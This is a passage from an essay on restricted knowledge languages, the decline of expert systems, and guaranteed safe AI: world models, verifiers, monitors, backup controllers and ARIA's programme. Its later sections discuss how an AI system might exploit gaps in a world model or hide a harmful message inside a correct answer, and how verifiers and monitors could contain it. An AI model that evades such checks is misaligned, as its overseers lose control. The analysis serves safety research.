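Suppose an engineer asks for two monitoring boards, 196 lines and one common board, which supplies power and connections. The first rule allows at most 7 − 2 = 5 line boards, but the second requires 196 ÷ 28 − 1 = 6. CLASSIC detects the contradiction, and PROSE displays a message explaining the problem and lets the engineer decide which request to change.

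CLASSIC itself can't do this arithmetic. The rules call a function written in C, an ordinary programming language. The function calculates the limit and returns it as a CLASSIC concept, in this case "at most five line boards". CLASSIC then checks that concept, like any other, against everything else recorded about the shelf. The function does the same job as one of NIKL's workarounds, but CLASSIC's designers provided a place for it, every product can use it, and CLASSIC's consistency checks apply to its result.

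Like NIKL, the version of CLASSIC used in PROSE could not express negation or the full form of "or". Wright and colleagues still reported no major problems in encoding AT&T's product knowledge, and found the language entirely adequate once they added a few hand-written functions.

### Upkeep compared with XCON

A team of seven delivered the first version of PROSE in eight months, using up to 56 person-months. That is more than McDermott needed for the first usable version of XCON, but the PROSE figure includes three user interfaces and testing, and the team could reuse most of the code for later products. The figure excludes the work of developing CLASSIC. The knowledge base made up only 15% of the first product's code, and the rest was conventional software.

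CLASSIC, like Digital's later rule language RIME, could make each change safer but could not slow how fast knowledge went out of date. Wright and colleagues wrote that some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as Digital's. XCON's maintainers had to know which rules competed, whereas a CLASSIC rule only adds a restriction to a description. Restrictions accumulate, and if two conflict, the program reports an error instead of choosing between them. CLASSIC also doesn't make the closed-world assumption, so adding a fact can't silently remove an old conclusion.

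Wright and colleagues compared this to programming in a language whose compiler catches many mistakes before the program runs. When AT&T made sweeping changes to the first product, the team updated only the knowledge base, and the programs for sales, engineering and customer service then used the updated version. Product experts could follow the CLASSIC code with a little help and corrected misunderstandings during reviews, whereas XCON's rules had needed a translator.

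This is the builders' own judgement. They listed the savings they expected from CLASSIC but gave no figures for the hours or errors it actually saved. There is better evidence that people used the system. McGuinness and Wright (1998) reported in *Conceptual modelling for configuration* that AT&T and Lucent, its equipment-making spin-off, had configured over $4 billion of equipment with PROSE since 1990.

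CLASSIC needed more than good behaviour in theory to be adopted. McGuinness and Patel-Schneider (1998), in *Usability Issues in Knowledge Representation Systems*, recalled that AT&T could not field PROSE until CLASSIC had a version in C and a way to recover from contradictions. For wide use, it then needed a component to explain CLASSIC's conclusions, and the project would have ended without a special tool for entering product knowledge. The team put most of its effort over several years into meeting needs like these.

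The explanations were harder to provide than the simplicity of the language suggests. A decision about one part could affect hundreds of others, so a contradiction might appear far from the request that caused it. CLASSIC then withdrew the conflicting conclusions to restore consistency, which also removed the information a user needed to see what had gone wrong, so the team had to save a record of the inconsistent state. In a demonstration program that configured stereo systems, the description of a typical system ran to four pages, and the team wrote a separate language to specify which parts were worth showing.

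The designers also relaxed the guarantee. *Subsumption in CLASSIC* explains that the program's method misses some conclusions under the standard reading of the language, because finding them all would have made reasoning about individual objects too slow. CLASSIC thus did not fully meet the first step of the restricted language thesis. The language also did not limit how long a hand-written function could run.

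### A medical terminology with a different restriction

The largest success for a restricted description language came later in medicine, where NIKL had done badly. Hospitals in many countries code patient records with SNOMED CT, a terminology of more than 300,000 medical concepts. Its logical definitions fit within OWL 2 EL, one of the restricted versions of the Web Ontology Language that the World Wide Web Consortium standardised in 2009. Classification in OWL 2 EL takes polynomial time, and current programs can classify all of SNOMED CT in seconds.

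OWL 2 EL allows definitions such as "an infection located in some part of the lung". In FL, that is (AND infection (SOME (RESTR site lung))), so OWL 2 EL includes the combination that RESTR made possible. Its designers kept classification fast by leaving out ALL instead, along with "or", "not" and counting. Without ALL, nobody can write the second description in the example about doctor friends, so the program never has to split that case. Nebel's conclusion about non-trivial languages was therefore too pessimistic, at least if a language that can define most of a hospital's vocabulary counts as non-trivial.

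OWL 2 EL also meets one of the needs that Doyle and Patil had identified. They wanted to be able to state that a disease of part of an organ is a disease of that organ, so that a classifier would place diseases of the nephron, the kidney's filtering unit, under kidney diseases. OWL 2 EL can express this as a single rule about locations and parts.

It still can't define essential hypertension as the cases left over when the known causes are excluded. But this gap matters less in SNOMED CT than it did in a diagnostic program, because a physician makes the diagnosis and chooses the code. The terminology only has to group that code with related ones, and a primitive placed under "hypertension" is enough for that.

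### What separated the successes from the failures

NIKL and CLASSIC had similar gaps, so the gaps alone can't explain why NIKL frustrated its users while CLASSIC served AT&T for years. The subjects they were used to describe explain more of the difference. AT&T decided what its products were, and its engineering drawings already listed every part a customer could order, when they could order it and how to work out the quantity. Nobody needed a category for parts that AT&T had not yet thought of. Medicine, however, uses categories such as essential hypertension, which covers causes that researchers have not yet found. Doyle and Patil also credited NIKL with several successes on limited tasks, which supports this explanation.

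The language also has to fit the subject. PROSE and SNOMED CT could each do without what their own language left out, but the other's language would have suited them badly. PROSE depended on counting slots and boards, which OWL 2 EL can't do. CLASSIC can express that all the sites of an infection are in the lung, but not that at least one of them is, so its definition of a lung infection would exclude any infection that had spread beyond the lung.

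Designers cannot foresee every use, so users also need an approved way to extend the language. CLASSIC provided functions for this, and countries that use SNOMED CT can add concepts through official extensions. Borgida's *Extensible Knowledge Representation* (1999) later proposed a more systematic method, with a procedure for specifying a new construct and a modular program into which developers could insert it. Approved extensions keep different users' additions compatible, which NIKL's users could not do on their own.

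These conditions rest on a handful of cases, and AT&T had an advantage that few companies could copy. Brachman headed the research department that helped the PROSE team, so the team could ask the language's designers when it got stuck. A company without such help might have found the same language as frustrating as NIKL.

The guarantee does not cover approved extensions. CLASSIC can't analyze a hand-written function, so its designers could only tell programmers how to write one. For example, a function that has accepted an object must not later reject it unless somebody has withdrawn information in between. AT&T's programmers had good reason to follow this rule, because breaking it would have produced wrong orders. The rule would offer little protection against a programmer or program that benefited from getting around the restriction.

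## The expert-system business: why buyers left and what survived

AT&T and Digital were unusual customers because both could get help from the researchers behind their systems. Most companies that tried expert systems in the 1980s bought a tool and perhaps a short training course, and many gave up within a few years. Evidence from the time shows that customers for specialised AI computers switched to ordinary computers, companies let working systems fall out of use, and database software absorbed the simpler parts of the technology. A more capable kind of AI does not seem to have replaced the rules, because machine learning became a serious commercial rival only later.

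### The boom in figures

The business began in 1981, when members of Feigenbaum's Stanford group founded two companies. By 1983 one of them, Teknowledge, expected annual sales of $3 million to $6 million, according to *Knowledge Science and Technology* (Gaines, 2000). In 1982 Japan started its Fifth Generation project, a national programme to build a new kind of computer for AI. The US Defense Department responded with its Strategic Computing programme, which paid large contractors to apply expert systems to military uses such as driverless vehicles.

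The main international AI conference drew over 7,500 people to Los Angeles in 1985, and Gaines compared the atmosphere to a rock concert. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts commercial investment that year at around $1 billion. In 1983 the British consultancy Butler Cox thought only pioneering companies should attempt expert systems, but Butler Cox (1987) told clients they had a "limited window of opportunity" to gain an advantage from such systems.

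Gaines reprints a 1985 forecast that the AI market would grow from 719 that year to 4,245 in 1990, apparently in millions of dollars. Specialised AI computers made up just over half of the 1985 total, and expert systems only a tenth. The market could therefore shrink a great deal without anyone giving up on rule-based systems.

### Ordinary computers replaced Lisp machines

Researchers wrote most early expert systems in Lisp, the main programming language of AI research. Symbolics, Texas Instruments and others sold workstations designed to run it, known as Lisp machines. General-purpose workstations from Sun and Apollo cost far less and had many more customers, and Senator describes how the Lisp machines failed to keep up. Companies that sold Lisp-based software suffered as well, and several vendors of expert-system tools went out of business in 1987 and 1988.

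*Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now* (Cutter Information Corp., 1990) reports that customers were moving away from Lisp but still buying rule-based tools. Its editor, Paul Harmon, estimated that American tool vendors earned $88 million from tools and related consulting in 1988 and $105 million in 1989. Sales of tools for mainframes, the large central computers that ran most corporate software, doubled from $11 million to $22 million. Harmon did not believe that any single number was correct, and a rival firm's estimates were about twice as high, but he was confident of the overall picture. Inference Corporation, one of the best-known vendors, had already switched most of its attention to a C version of its tool, which ran on ordinary machines.

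Cheaper computers therefore explain why the hardware makers failed, but not why anyone would stop using expert systems, which had become cheaper to run. In Britain the specialised machines had hardly mattered. In *Expert systems in UK business*, d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins thought that 70% to 80% of the tools companies had installed might be for personal computers.

### Forecasts that sales could not meet

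The 1985 forecast put expert-system sales at 570 in 1989. Harmon's estimate for that year is less than 40% of that, even if doubled to match his rival's. The forecast and the estimate may not cover the same products or countries, but *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) also describes a market that was predicted to reach $4 billion and turned out about ten times smaller.

Forecasts were high partly because the first customers were not typical. The Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018) is the transcript of a meeting where founders of the main companies argued about what had gone wrong. Brad Allen of Inference recalled that the company was earning $1 million a month almost as soon as it shipped its product. He called this an illusion, because the buyers were early adopters and federal money had distorted the market. After trying the technology, these organisations decided that it was too expensive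 or that they could do the work themselves.

Feigenbaum described a "giant wall" between the research groups that experimented with expert systems and the departments that ran a company's computers. When he tried to sell a Lisp-based tool to Shell's computing department, the manager thought he was crazy. A failure in these departments' systems could cost a fortune in a day, so they had good reason to refuse an unfamiliar language.

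High expectations also endangered individual projects. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) reports that Digital almost cancelled XCON three times because people took the word "expert" literally and the prototype kept making mistakes.

Disappointed expectations can explain why investors lost interest in a market that was still growing, but they are a less convincing explanation for its later decline. In January 1990 Harmon declared that the "AI winter", the slump in funding and interest, was over, and predicted even better years in 1991 and 1992. By then the weakest vendors had gone, and buyers had several years' experience of what the tools could do. Yet the market for both mainframe and personal-computer tools faded, as Harmon said at the 2018 meeting.

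### Why working systems fell out of use

Gill's survey is the best evidence about the systems themselves. He started from a catalogue of commercial expert systems compiled in 1987, traced a subset of them by telephone, and gathered detailed information on each. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third were still thriving.

The short-lived systems had not generally failed to meet their technical or economic goals. Gill found that the most important causes were managerial:

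- Users did not accept the system.
- The company could not retain the people who had developed it.
- The system never made a successful transition from development to maintenance.
- The organisation's priorities changed.

Companies were therefore dropping programs that worked and paid for themselves, which counts against brittleness and the cost of upkeep as simple explanations. But the survey doesn't rule out either. A prototype that was too brittle to use would probably never have been listed in a catalogue of commercial applications. And the second and third causes are upkeep problems, even if the remedy is managerial. When a developer leaves, someone else has to understand the rules well enough to change them, and Digital's group had needed about a year and a lot of outside help to take over XCON.

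Buyers could often afford expert systems. Feigenbaum told the Computer History Museum meeting that XCON's upkeep cost Digital $2.7 million a year in 1987 dollars. With 3,100 changes a year, that was about $870 per change, compared with estimated savings of about $8,000 per change. Small systems were cheaper still. d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that a typical British project took three person-months to two person-years to build, and they judged its upkeep far less onerous than that of a large program in COBOL, the standard business language.

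One example is a British Telecom system for finding faults in office telephones. It had 270 rules and took less than ten days of the expert's time. Its main builder, who had never made an expert system before, spent 14 weeks on it. Three repair centres were using it, and at one of them an engineer who was not an expert could now repair the circuit boards without help.

d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins approached 15 British organisations, chosen because they were likely to have useful experience. Even in this favourable sample, the most advanced companies had only 8 to 12 systems in use, and a slightly larger group had two to five. Teams averaged two or three people. Each project depended on the support of a local manager, whom they called its "father", and tended to wither when he moved to another job. They named this as the chief reason why some large developments failed. Their conclusion, reached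 independently of Gill's and in another country, makes his managerial explanation more credible.

Nobody knows how many systems were in use at the peak. Adlam and a colleague searched the literature for systems in actual use and found few, while *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440. Almost all the papers in the larger survey dated from 1986 or later, which may explain much of the difference. Published reports can also undercount systems, because companies kept valuable ones secret, and overcount them, because companies seldom publish a paper when they switch one off. According to *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, a survey of British organisations found very little use of expert systems, often in routine roles.

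### Brittleness and the jobs that builders avoided

Brittleness probably did more to keep the market small than to end the use of existing systems. Bobrow and his co-authors, who worked at Xerox, advised builders to choose a task that takes an expert an hour or two. If the task takes only a few minutes, simpler software can probably do it, and if it takes much longer, it probably requires too much knowledge. They called common sense a "tar pit" to avoid. They also warned against tasks that depend on understanding English, complicated spatial or causal relations, or what people intend.

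This was sensible advice, and British companies seem to have reached the same policy by themselves. d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins noted that academics taught that getting knowledge out of experts was very hard, while practitioners reported little difficulty. Practitioners found it easier because they avoided any project where the expertise was hard to put into words.

A builder who followed these rules would rarely see a system fail badly outside its scope. But the rules excluded most of what professionals do. Senator makes this point about medicine, where a program that solved diagnosis would not have helped doctors much, because diagnosis is a small part of their work.

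The founders still disagreed in 2018 about whether a larger market had existed. Harmon thought that a few businesses needed expert systems, while many needed something simpler. Lenat, who had advised Inference, blamed the difficulty of the tools. He recalled that customers who bought Inference's product usually began by turning off the advanced features, including separate contexts, because they did not understand them. The remaining features were not quite enough to make the product cost-effective. On either account, customers in the 1980s were not asking for a more expressive system.

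### What replaced the rules

Some expert systems competed with simpler hardware or with other ways to get expertise. A Xerox team spent three months on a prototype called DARN, which was to help technicians diagnose a disk unit whose faults took up 30% to 50% of their group's resources. When the team returned after a three-month pause, Xerox had replaced the unit with one that had a single circuit board. A technician could just swap the board, so the rules were useless. Gaines adds that corporate training and, from the mid-1990s, the web gave companies other ways to get expertise, since an employee with a question could now look for a person who knew the answer.

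Conventional software companies built part of the technology into their own products. Feigenbaum recalled that employees of the database company Oracle attended a tutorial he gave in the mid-1980s. By the afternoon coffee break, they had told him that they could put rules inside their own product and did not need the expert-system companies. Senator confirms that rule processing became a feature of Oracle and other database systems. These features usually lacked a full inference engine, so buyers who chose them gave up some expressivity in return for rules that worked with the data they already had.

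In at least one account, expert systems lost to a technically better rival. In a reader's comment on Software Memories' *AI memories*, an industry analyst's recollections, a former employee of Smarts, a competitor, describes the mid-1990s market for diagnosing faults in computer networks. The best rule-based products could process only a couple of network changes per second, which was orders of magnitude too slow, and they gave absurd answers to problems slightly outside their knowledge. Smarts used an entirely different technology and, by this account, won easily. The commenter worked for the winner, but both complaints fit what is known about large rule bases.

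Machine learning came too late to explain most of the decline. Most of the systems in Gill's survey were out of use by 1992, and Senator dates the widespread use of learning from large data sets to the 2000s. Harmon (2017), in *Where In the World Are Rules-Based Expert Systems*, writes that by the end of the 1980s most researchers had turned from rules to approaches that offered better chances for learning. But businesses could not yet buy much of what these researchers were working on. Harmon's 1990 review noted that neural networks, which learn from examples, had few commercial applications. An article in Tech Monitor from the early 1990s was still only predicting the success of neural networks and fuzzy logic (a way of reasoning with degrees of truth), which it called the most promising successors to knowledge-based systems.

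The episode only weakly supports the claim that more expressive AI drives out restricted AI. Some buyers moved to the same kind of rules on cheaper machines, others moved to simpler rules inside a database, and many stopped using a system with no sign that they had found a better one. The history is stronger evidence that a restricted system can lose its users even when it works, because no one in the organisation has the job of looking after it. Researchers did move towards learning in the 1980s, which may have mattered later because it left fewer people working on the weaknesses of rules.

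### Rules under other names

The four best-known start-ups, Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and Carnegie Group, no longer exist as independent companies, but rule-based products still exist. After the expert-system market faded, several of the old tool vendors began to sell "business rules" software, which applies a company's written procedures automatically. Banks and government agencies were the main customers. Harmon explained at the 2018 meeting that this software worked where expert systems had failed because the knowledge was already in a rulebook, so nobody had to extract it from an expert.

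Tax software such as TurboTax, which the founders also counted as a descendant, has the same advantage. Legislators define the terms and publish the rules, so a closed vocabulary can match the subject closely, much as PROSE matched AT&T's product catalogue.

Taking rules from a written source reduces the initial work of creating them, but not the work of maintaining them. Harmon had heard that the bank Wells Fargo had a team of 300 people working on its rules. Even if that figure is only roughly right, the team was many times larger than the group that maintained XCON in 1980, even though it did not have to interview experts.

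Some systems of the original kind lasted too. Gaines describes one built with a tool called G2 that monitored fermentation tanks at the drug company Eli Lilly. Within a few weeks the plant's expert, Phil, was satisfied that it reached the same conclusions he would have, and it freed 40 hours of his time a month. The program paged Phil or an assistant whenever it detected a problem or its conclusion about a tank was uncertain. Phil retired in 1993, and engineers at the company were still writing about the system's success in 2000. The company had arranged for a person to take over in doubtful cases, whereas most expert systems left such cases to the user's judgement.

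### What safety specialists said at the time

In May 1988, engineers and researchers met in Copenhagen for a one-day seminar on the safety and risks of using expert systems. The psychologist Erik Hollnagel edited the resulting book, *The Reliability of Expert Systems* (1989), which sums up the difficulty in one line: "we want them to do perfectly things that we don't really understand."

J. R. Ravetz, who studied how people manage uncertainty in science, reviewed the book. He wrote that Hollnagel listed ways an expert system can increase the very risks its owners hope to reduce. He also wrote that J. Robert Taylor, discussing safety in industrial plants, put the largest manageable system at a few hundred rules, perhaps enough for only one or a few components of a large plant.

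XCON had thousands of rules by then, but the two cases are compatible. Digital could manage a rule base it did not fully understand because a supervisor checked the output and mistakes cost money but did not endanger lives. In a chemical plant, engineers would need to know beforehand that the rules were right. Taylor's estimate also means that a whole plant would need many separate rule bases, and checking each one would not show how they behave together.

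Another chapter warned that builders barely considered whether a system's model of its subject was adequate, although an untested system could easily do more harm than good. Didier Dubois, a specialist in formal methods for uncertainty, covered the mathematics and acknowledged that some cases remained unsolved, including conflicting conclusions and evidence meant to strengthen other evidence. MYCIN's certainty factors had the second problem when two rules relied on related findings.

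Some builders had found practical ways to make missing information less dangerous. British Gas used a program, CORPS, to predict how long the tubing in a new gas well would last before it corroded. Early in a design, engineers know only a few of the values the calculation needs. CORPS assumed the worst case for the rest, so its errors should have been on the side of caution. This default is much safer than the closed-world assumption, which treats any unrecorded hazard as absent. The corrosion expert also ran the program himself and adjusted its answers before passing them on, because he understood the limits of its model. CORPS cut the time he needed for the job from half a day to a few minutes.

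These specialists worried about programs with too little knowledge and about users who trusted those programs too much. They were not trying to contain a system that might work against its operators, and Ravetz's account of the seminar contains no proposal to use a small language for that purpose.

Their warnings may not have reached many builders. In *Book reviews*, Nicholls, a computer scientist at Oxford, assessed a committee's report on knowledge-based systems that included recommendations for regulation and good practice. He wrote that following the report's warnings would reduce many of his own fears, but he thought people might ignore them in the rush to install new systems.

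## Guaranteed safe AI: proofs about a model of the world

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals that would let a powerful AI system act only after a separate program has checked a mathematical guarantee that the action is safe. The AI system can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the restriction applies to its outputs. People write the restriction in a formal language, much as the builders of expert systems wrote rules. Those builders mostly wanted a program that worked, whereas this restriction is meant to contain a system that might act against its operators. The guarantee holds only for a model of the world, so it doesn't cover harm from anything the model leaves out.

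### A planner that could refuse orders

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, worked out an early version for software agents. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to bring disk use below 90%, and the agent deletes irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up. To prevent this, the user can give the agent a constraint:

dont-disturb(f is on tape, or f is a file)

The agent may not take any action that makes the statement in brackets false for any f. Deleting a file makes the second half false, so the agent may delete a file only if a copy is on tape, which makes the first half true.

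Before the agent's planner settles on deleting a file called paper.tex, it calculates when the deletion would break the constraint, which is whenever the paper is not on tape. It then has four options. It can go ahead if the effect was already true at the start, because the action does no new damage. If the action has the effect only in some circumstances, the planner can avoid those circumstances. It can also add a step that removes the conflict, or drop the action and look for another plan. The first two options don't apply here, so the planner either copies the paper to tape or leaves it alone. If it can free space only by destroying valuable files, it refuses the order.

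Weld and Etzioni limited the form of the constraints to keep this check fast, and compared their approach to the restricted languages of Levesque and Brachman. They also assumed that the agent has complete and correct information, that nothing but the agent changes the world, and that each action's description lists all its effects. Even with those assumptions, an agent that overwrote paper.tex with blanks would satisfy the constraint, because the result would still be a file. Weld and Etzioni ended by asking how to weaken the assumptions of complete information and a static world.

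### World model, specification and verifier

Thirty years later, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a design for much more capable systems. It has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification states, in the terms of that model, which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks whether the system or its output meets the specification according to the model. If so, it produces a certificate, which can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

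One proposed example of guaranteed safe AI is a machine that makes DNA. An AI system proposes a sequence. The world model relates molecular structures to disease, and the specification says that the risk of harmful use must stay below a set limit. If the verifier can show that the risk is below the limit, the machine makes the sequence. Otherwise the machine does nothing, even if the sequence is harmless.

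The verifier can check the AI system's answer without tracing how the system found it. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is mechanical, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code can do it. An untrusted AI system can therefore search for a proof, and a small program that people have examined can check it. This also weakens one objection from complexity theory. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* argues that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental limits, partly because even simple forms of self-verification are NP-complete. NP-complete problems can be very slow to solve, but a proposed solution is quick to check.

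Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. World models range from none, through a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, to models fully audited by experts or proved to follow from physics. Verifiers range from improvised tests to a proof short enough for a person to read, and only the top three of the eleven levels count as strong. The grades are separate, so a flawless proof can rely on a poor world model.

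The paper also argues that the design could lower the alignment tax. Developers have to run new tests for each new AI system, but they can reuse a world model and a specification. This saves work when the AI changes and the subject being modeled stays the same, but it doesn't reduce the kind of upkeep that Digital faced, where the subject itself changed.

### How the closed world comes back

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification. Reiter's closed-world assumption similarly required total knowledge of a subject. If the model omits an effect, the verifier treats it as impossible.

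A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let ε be the certificate's limit on the probability of harm when the world behaves as the model allows, and let δ be the probability that it does not. Then

P(harm) = P(harm, inside the model) + P(harm, outside the model) ≤ ε + δ

Suppose that ε is one in a million and that the model fails to cover one case in a thousand. The total is at most 0.000001 + 0.001 = 0.001001, or about one in a thousand. The figure on the certificate is correct, but it accounts for only about 0.1% of this limit. Reducing ε to one in a billion would lower the limit by about 0.1%. Halving the share of cases the model fails to cover would nearly halve it.

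Errors also build up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps in the model will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. If δ is one in a thousand, this lower bound is 99% for 10 steps but 37% for 1,000. They suggest running a system for a limited period and then verifying it again. This helps only if somebody uses new observations to correct the model between runs, since a hundred short runs with the same undetected error are as risky as one long run.

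It is hard to show that δ is small. If engineers compare a model with reality in 3,000 randomly chosen cases and find no mismatch, they can be 95% confident only that the model fails in fewer than about one case in a thousand. To match a certificate of one in a million, they would need about three million cases with no mismatch, all drawn from the conditions in which the system will run.

Those conditions may not last. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create situations without precedent, which would raise δ after deployment. An adversary can also look for the gaps. They mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs about the software were still valid but did not cover the attack. A gap that almost never matters by accident can matter every time if a person, or an AI system searching for a plan,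 benefits from using it.

### Leaving a value open

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that these gaps prevent formal verification from working against the threats people worry about most. His best example is the 2021 landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make the lander's software fail. They proved nothing about the physics of the landing or what would happen if a transistor broke. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for around 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

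Dickson thinks biology is much harder to model than a spacecraft. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, which was near the limit of what anyone could do. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and he argues that predicting a new virus's effects precisely would mean simulating all of them for years. Engineers would also need to measure the body's state in enough detail to start the simulation.

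Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. Suppose a model specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. A verifier then has to show that the system is safe at every temperature below 50, and nobody has to predict which one will occur. Modellers can treat a person the same way, by listing everything the person might do and requiring safety in each case. Such a model allows more possibilities than the world does, so a proof that covers all of them also covers what actually happens. The drawback is that the verifier will reject some safe actions.

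Ammann applies this to viruses. She says that to prove a virus cannot infect people, it is enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus into a cell, the virus is harmless. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work.

This is a good answer to Dickson's demand for a complete simulation, because it replaces the closed-world assumption with open-world reasoning. But it can treat as unknown only the values of things the model already represents, so it doesn't help with a closed vocabulary. Dickson mentioned that a DNA sequence could also do harm if inserted directly into a person's cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. A check on how viruses enter cells would not detect that, however cautiously its designers set it.

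Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, prefers to avoid the prediction. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he proposes that a biosafety board approve a list of sequences and that the machine make only those. A proof would then have to show only that nobody can get around the list, which is much easier than proving that an arbitrary sequence is safe. But the board would have to judge which sequences are safe, and nobody could make a new sequence until the board approves it.

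The same difficulty arises in software, where the rules are fully known. One commenter on Dickson's post accepts that a programmer could prove that a program always meets its specification. Proving that it will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server is harder, because the programmer would first have to describe that server and every other system the program might reach.

### Backup controllers

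Some of the remaining risk can be managed while the system is running. Dalrymple and colleagues want a monitor to compare the model's predictions with what actually happens, and to hand control to a simpler, trusted backup system if the two diverge. Ammann describes a version in which the verifier has to prove only that the backup could still recover, not that the AI controller is safe.

Suppose a chemical tank must stay below 50 degrees. The backup controller turns off the heat, but the tank may warm by up to 4 more degrees before it cools. The backup can therefore recover from anything below 46 degrees. If the AI controller can raise the temperature by at most 3 degrees in one step, it may continue at 42 degrees, since the tank would reach at most 45. At 44 degrees, the next step could bring the tank to 47, so the backup takes over. The verifier checks only a step or two ahead, which also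 answers Dickson's complaint that guarantees would hold only for short periods.

In the earlier calculation, a backup that safely handled 99% of the cases outside the model would lower the limit on harm from 0.001001 to 0.000011, or about one in 90,000. No improvement in the proof could lower it nearly as much. A monitor would also show when part of a model had gone out of date. XCON's maintainers had depended on complaints from assembly plants to learn this.

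But a monitor can react only to what its sensors measure. If the wall of the tank is corroding, the temperature may look normal until the tank leaks. And after some actions, the system cannot return to a safe state, because nobody can recall a released virus or a message that somebody has read.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where researchers drafted the 2024 paper and turned down an offer to be a co-author. He responded to Ammann's reply by saying that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This is a fair objection to the word "guaranteed", but it is less convincing against the design, because a monitor deals with cases that fall outside the model and therefore outside the proof.

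### Which jobs fit

Ammann does not think the approach suits chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify what is safe. She recommends it for systems that scientists understand well and that don't depend on what particular individuals do, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Expert-system builders similarly learned to avoid tasks that required common sense.

Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood subjects when they discuss whether the approach is feasible, but about the dangers of general AI when they discuss why it matters. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could together provide broad protection, especially if they secured power, water and computer networks against attack. That would reduce the damage a hostile AI system could do, but it would not restrict a general system that somebody ran without a verifier.

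The most extreme restriction in Ammann's reply is meant to stop an AI system from hiding a harmful message or side effect inside a correct answer. She suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, so it controls at most one bit of information. This would be very strong containment, but few practical tasks have exactly one correct solution. There are usually many good delivery schedules or ways to write a program. Ammann would relax the rule in such cases and limit how much choice the system has.

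Each restriction adds to the alignment tax. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified tools, but says that doing this instead of building generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) also gives a theoretical reason to expect some loss of capability. It defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, a trusted system as one that people assume to be safe, and general intelligence as always matching or exceeding human ability. It proves that no system can meet all three definitions, so a safe and trusted system must fall short of people on at least one task. These definitions are very strict, though, and the shortfall could be too small for any customer to notice.

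### How Britain's programme changed course

The largest test of these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Dalrymple designed it, and work began in mid-2024. In *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 statement of the programme's aims, Ammann writes that the original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through verified gatekeepers.

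In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI models to write proofs and formal models. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of these abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million for this work to software tools for modelling and verification. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and chose to concentrate on cybersecurity. Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple, who remains an adviser, as director. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

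The second reason Ammann's statement gives for the change is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page adds that rapid progress has falsified the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. This is a severe form of the competitive problem. A gatekeeper restrains only the systems that people choose to put behind it, so it offers much less protection if anyone can obtain a similar model without one.

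ARIA is now paying £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. This is a sensible place to begin because engineers design the software and can inspect all of it, so a model can match it closely, as it did with AT&T's product catalogue. There is also a good precedent in HACMS, an American military research programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. Proofs at that time took a great deal of expert labour, and the amount grew quickly with the size of the system.

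ARIA's new aim is more modest than restraining powerful AI. Verified software can protect a water plant from an AI system that attacks it, even if no one has made that system safe.

### Proofs are cheap, but specifications still need checking

Dickson predicted that AI would help with proofs long before it helped much with models and specifications, and he was right about proofs. In her reply to the critics, Ammann reports that language models trained with feedback from proof-checking programs raised the success rate on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, from 26% to 63% within a year.

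Proving software correct has also become much easier when somebody supplies the specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus, and 27% in Lean. Dafny was designed for this kind of work, while Lean is a language mathematicians use to write proofs that a program can check. Models have improved a great deal since then, so their success rates are probably much higher now.

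A high success rate can mean very little if the specification is weak. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification says only that the result must be at least zero. A program that always returns zero can be proved to meet this specification, even though it gives the wrong answer for the list 5, 3, 7.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such proofs covered. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote simple programs in Dafny, using a method from an earlier paper. On one standard set of problems, Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs stated no condition on the result, and only 1.9% referred to a definition in a separate specification. So for most of them, the verifier had confirmed things like whether the program would finish, but not whether its answer was right.

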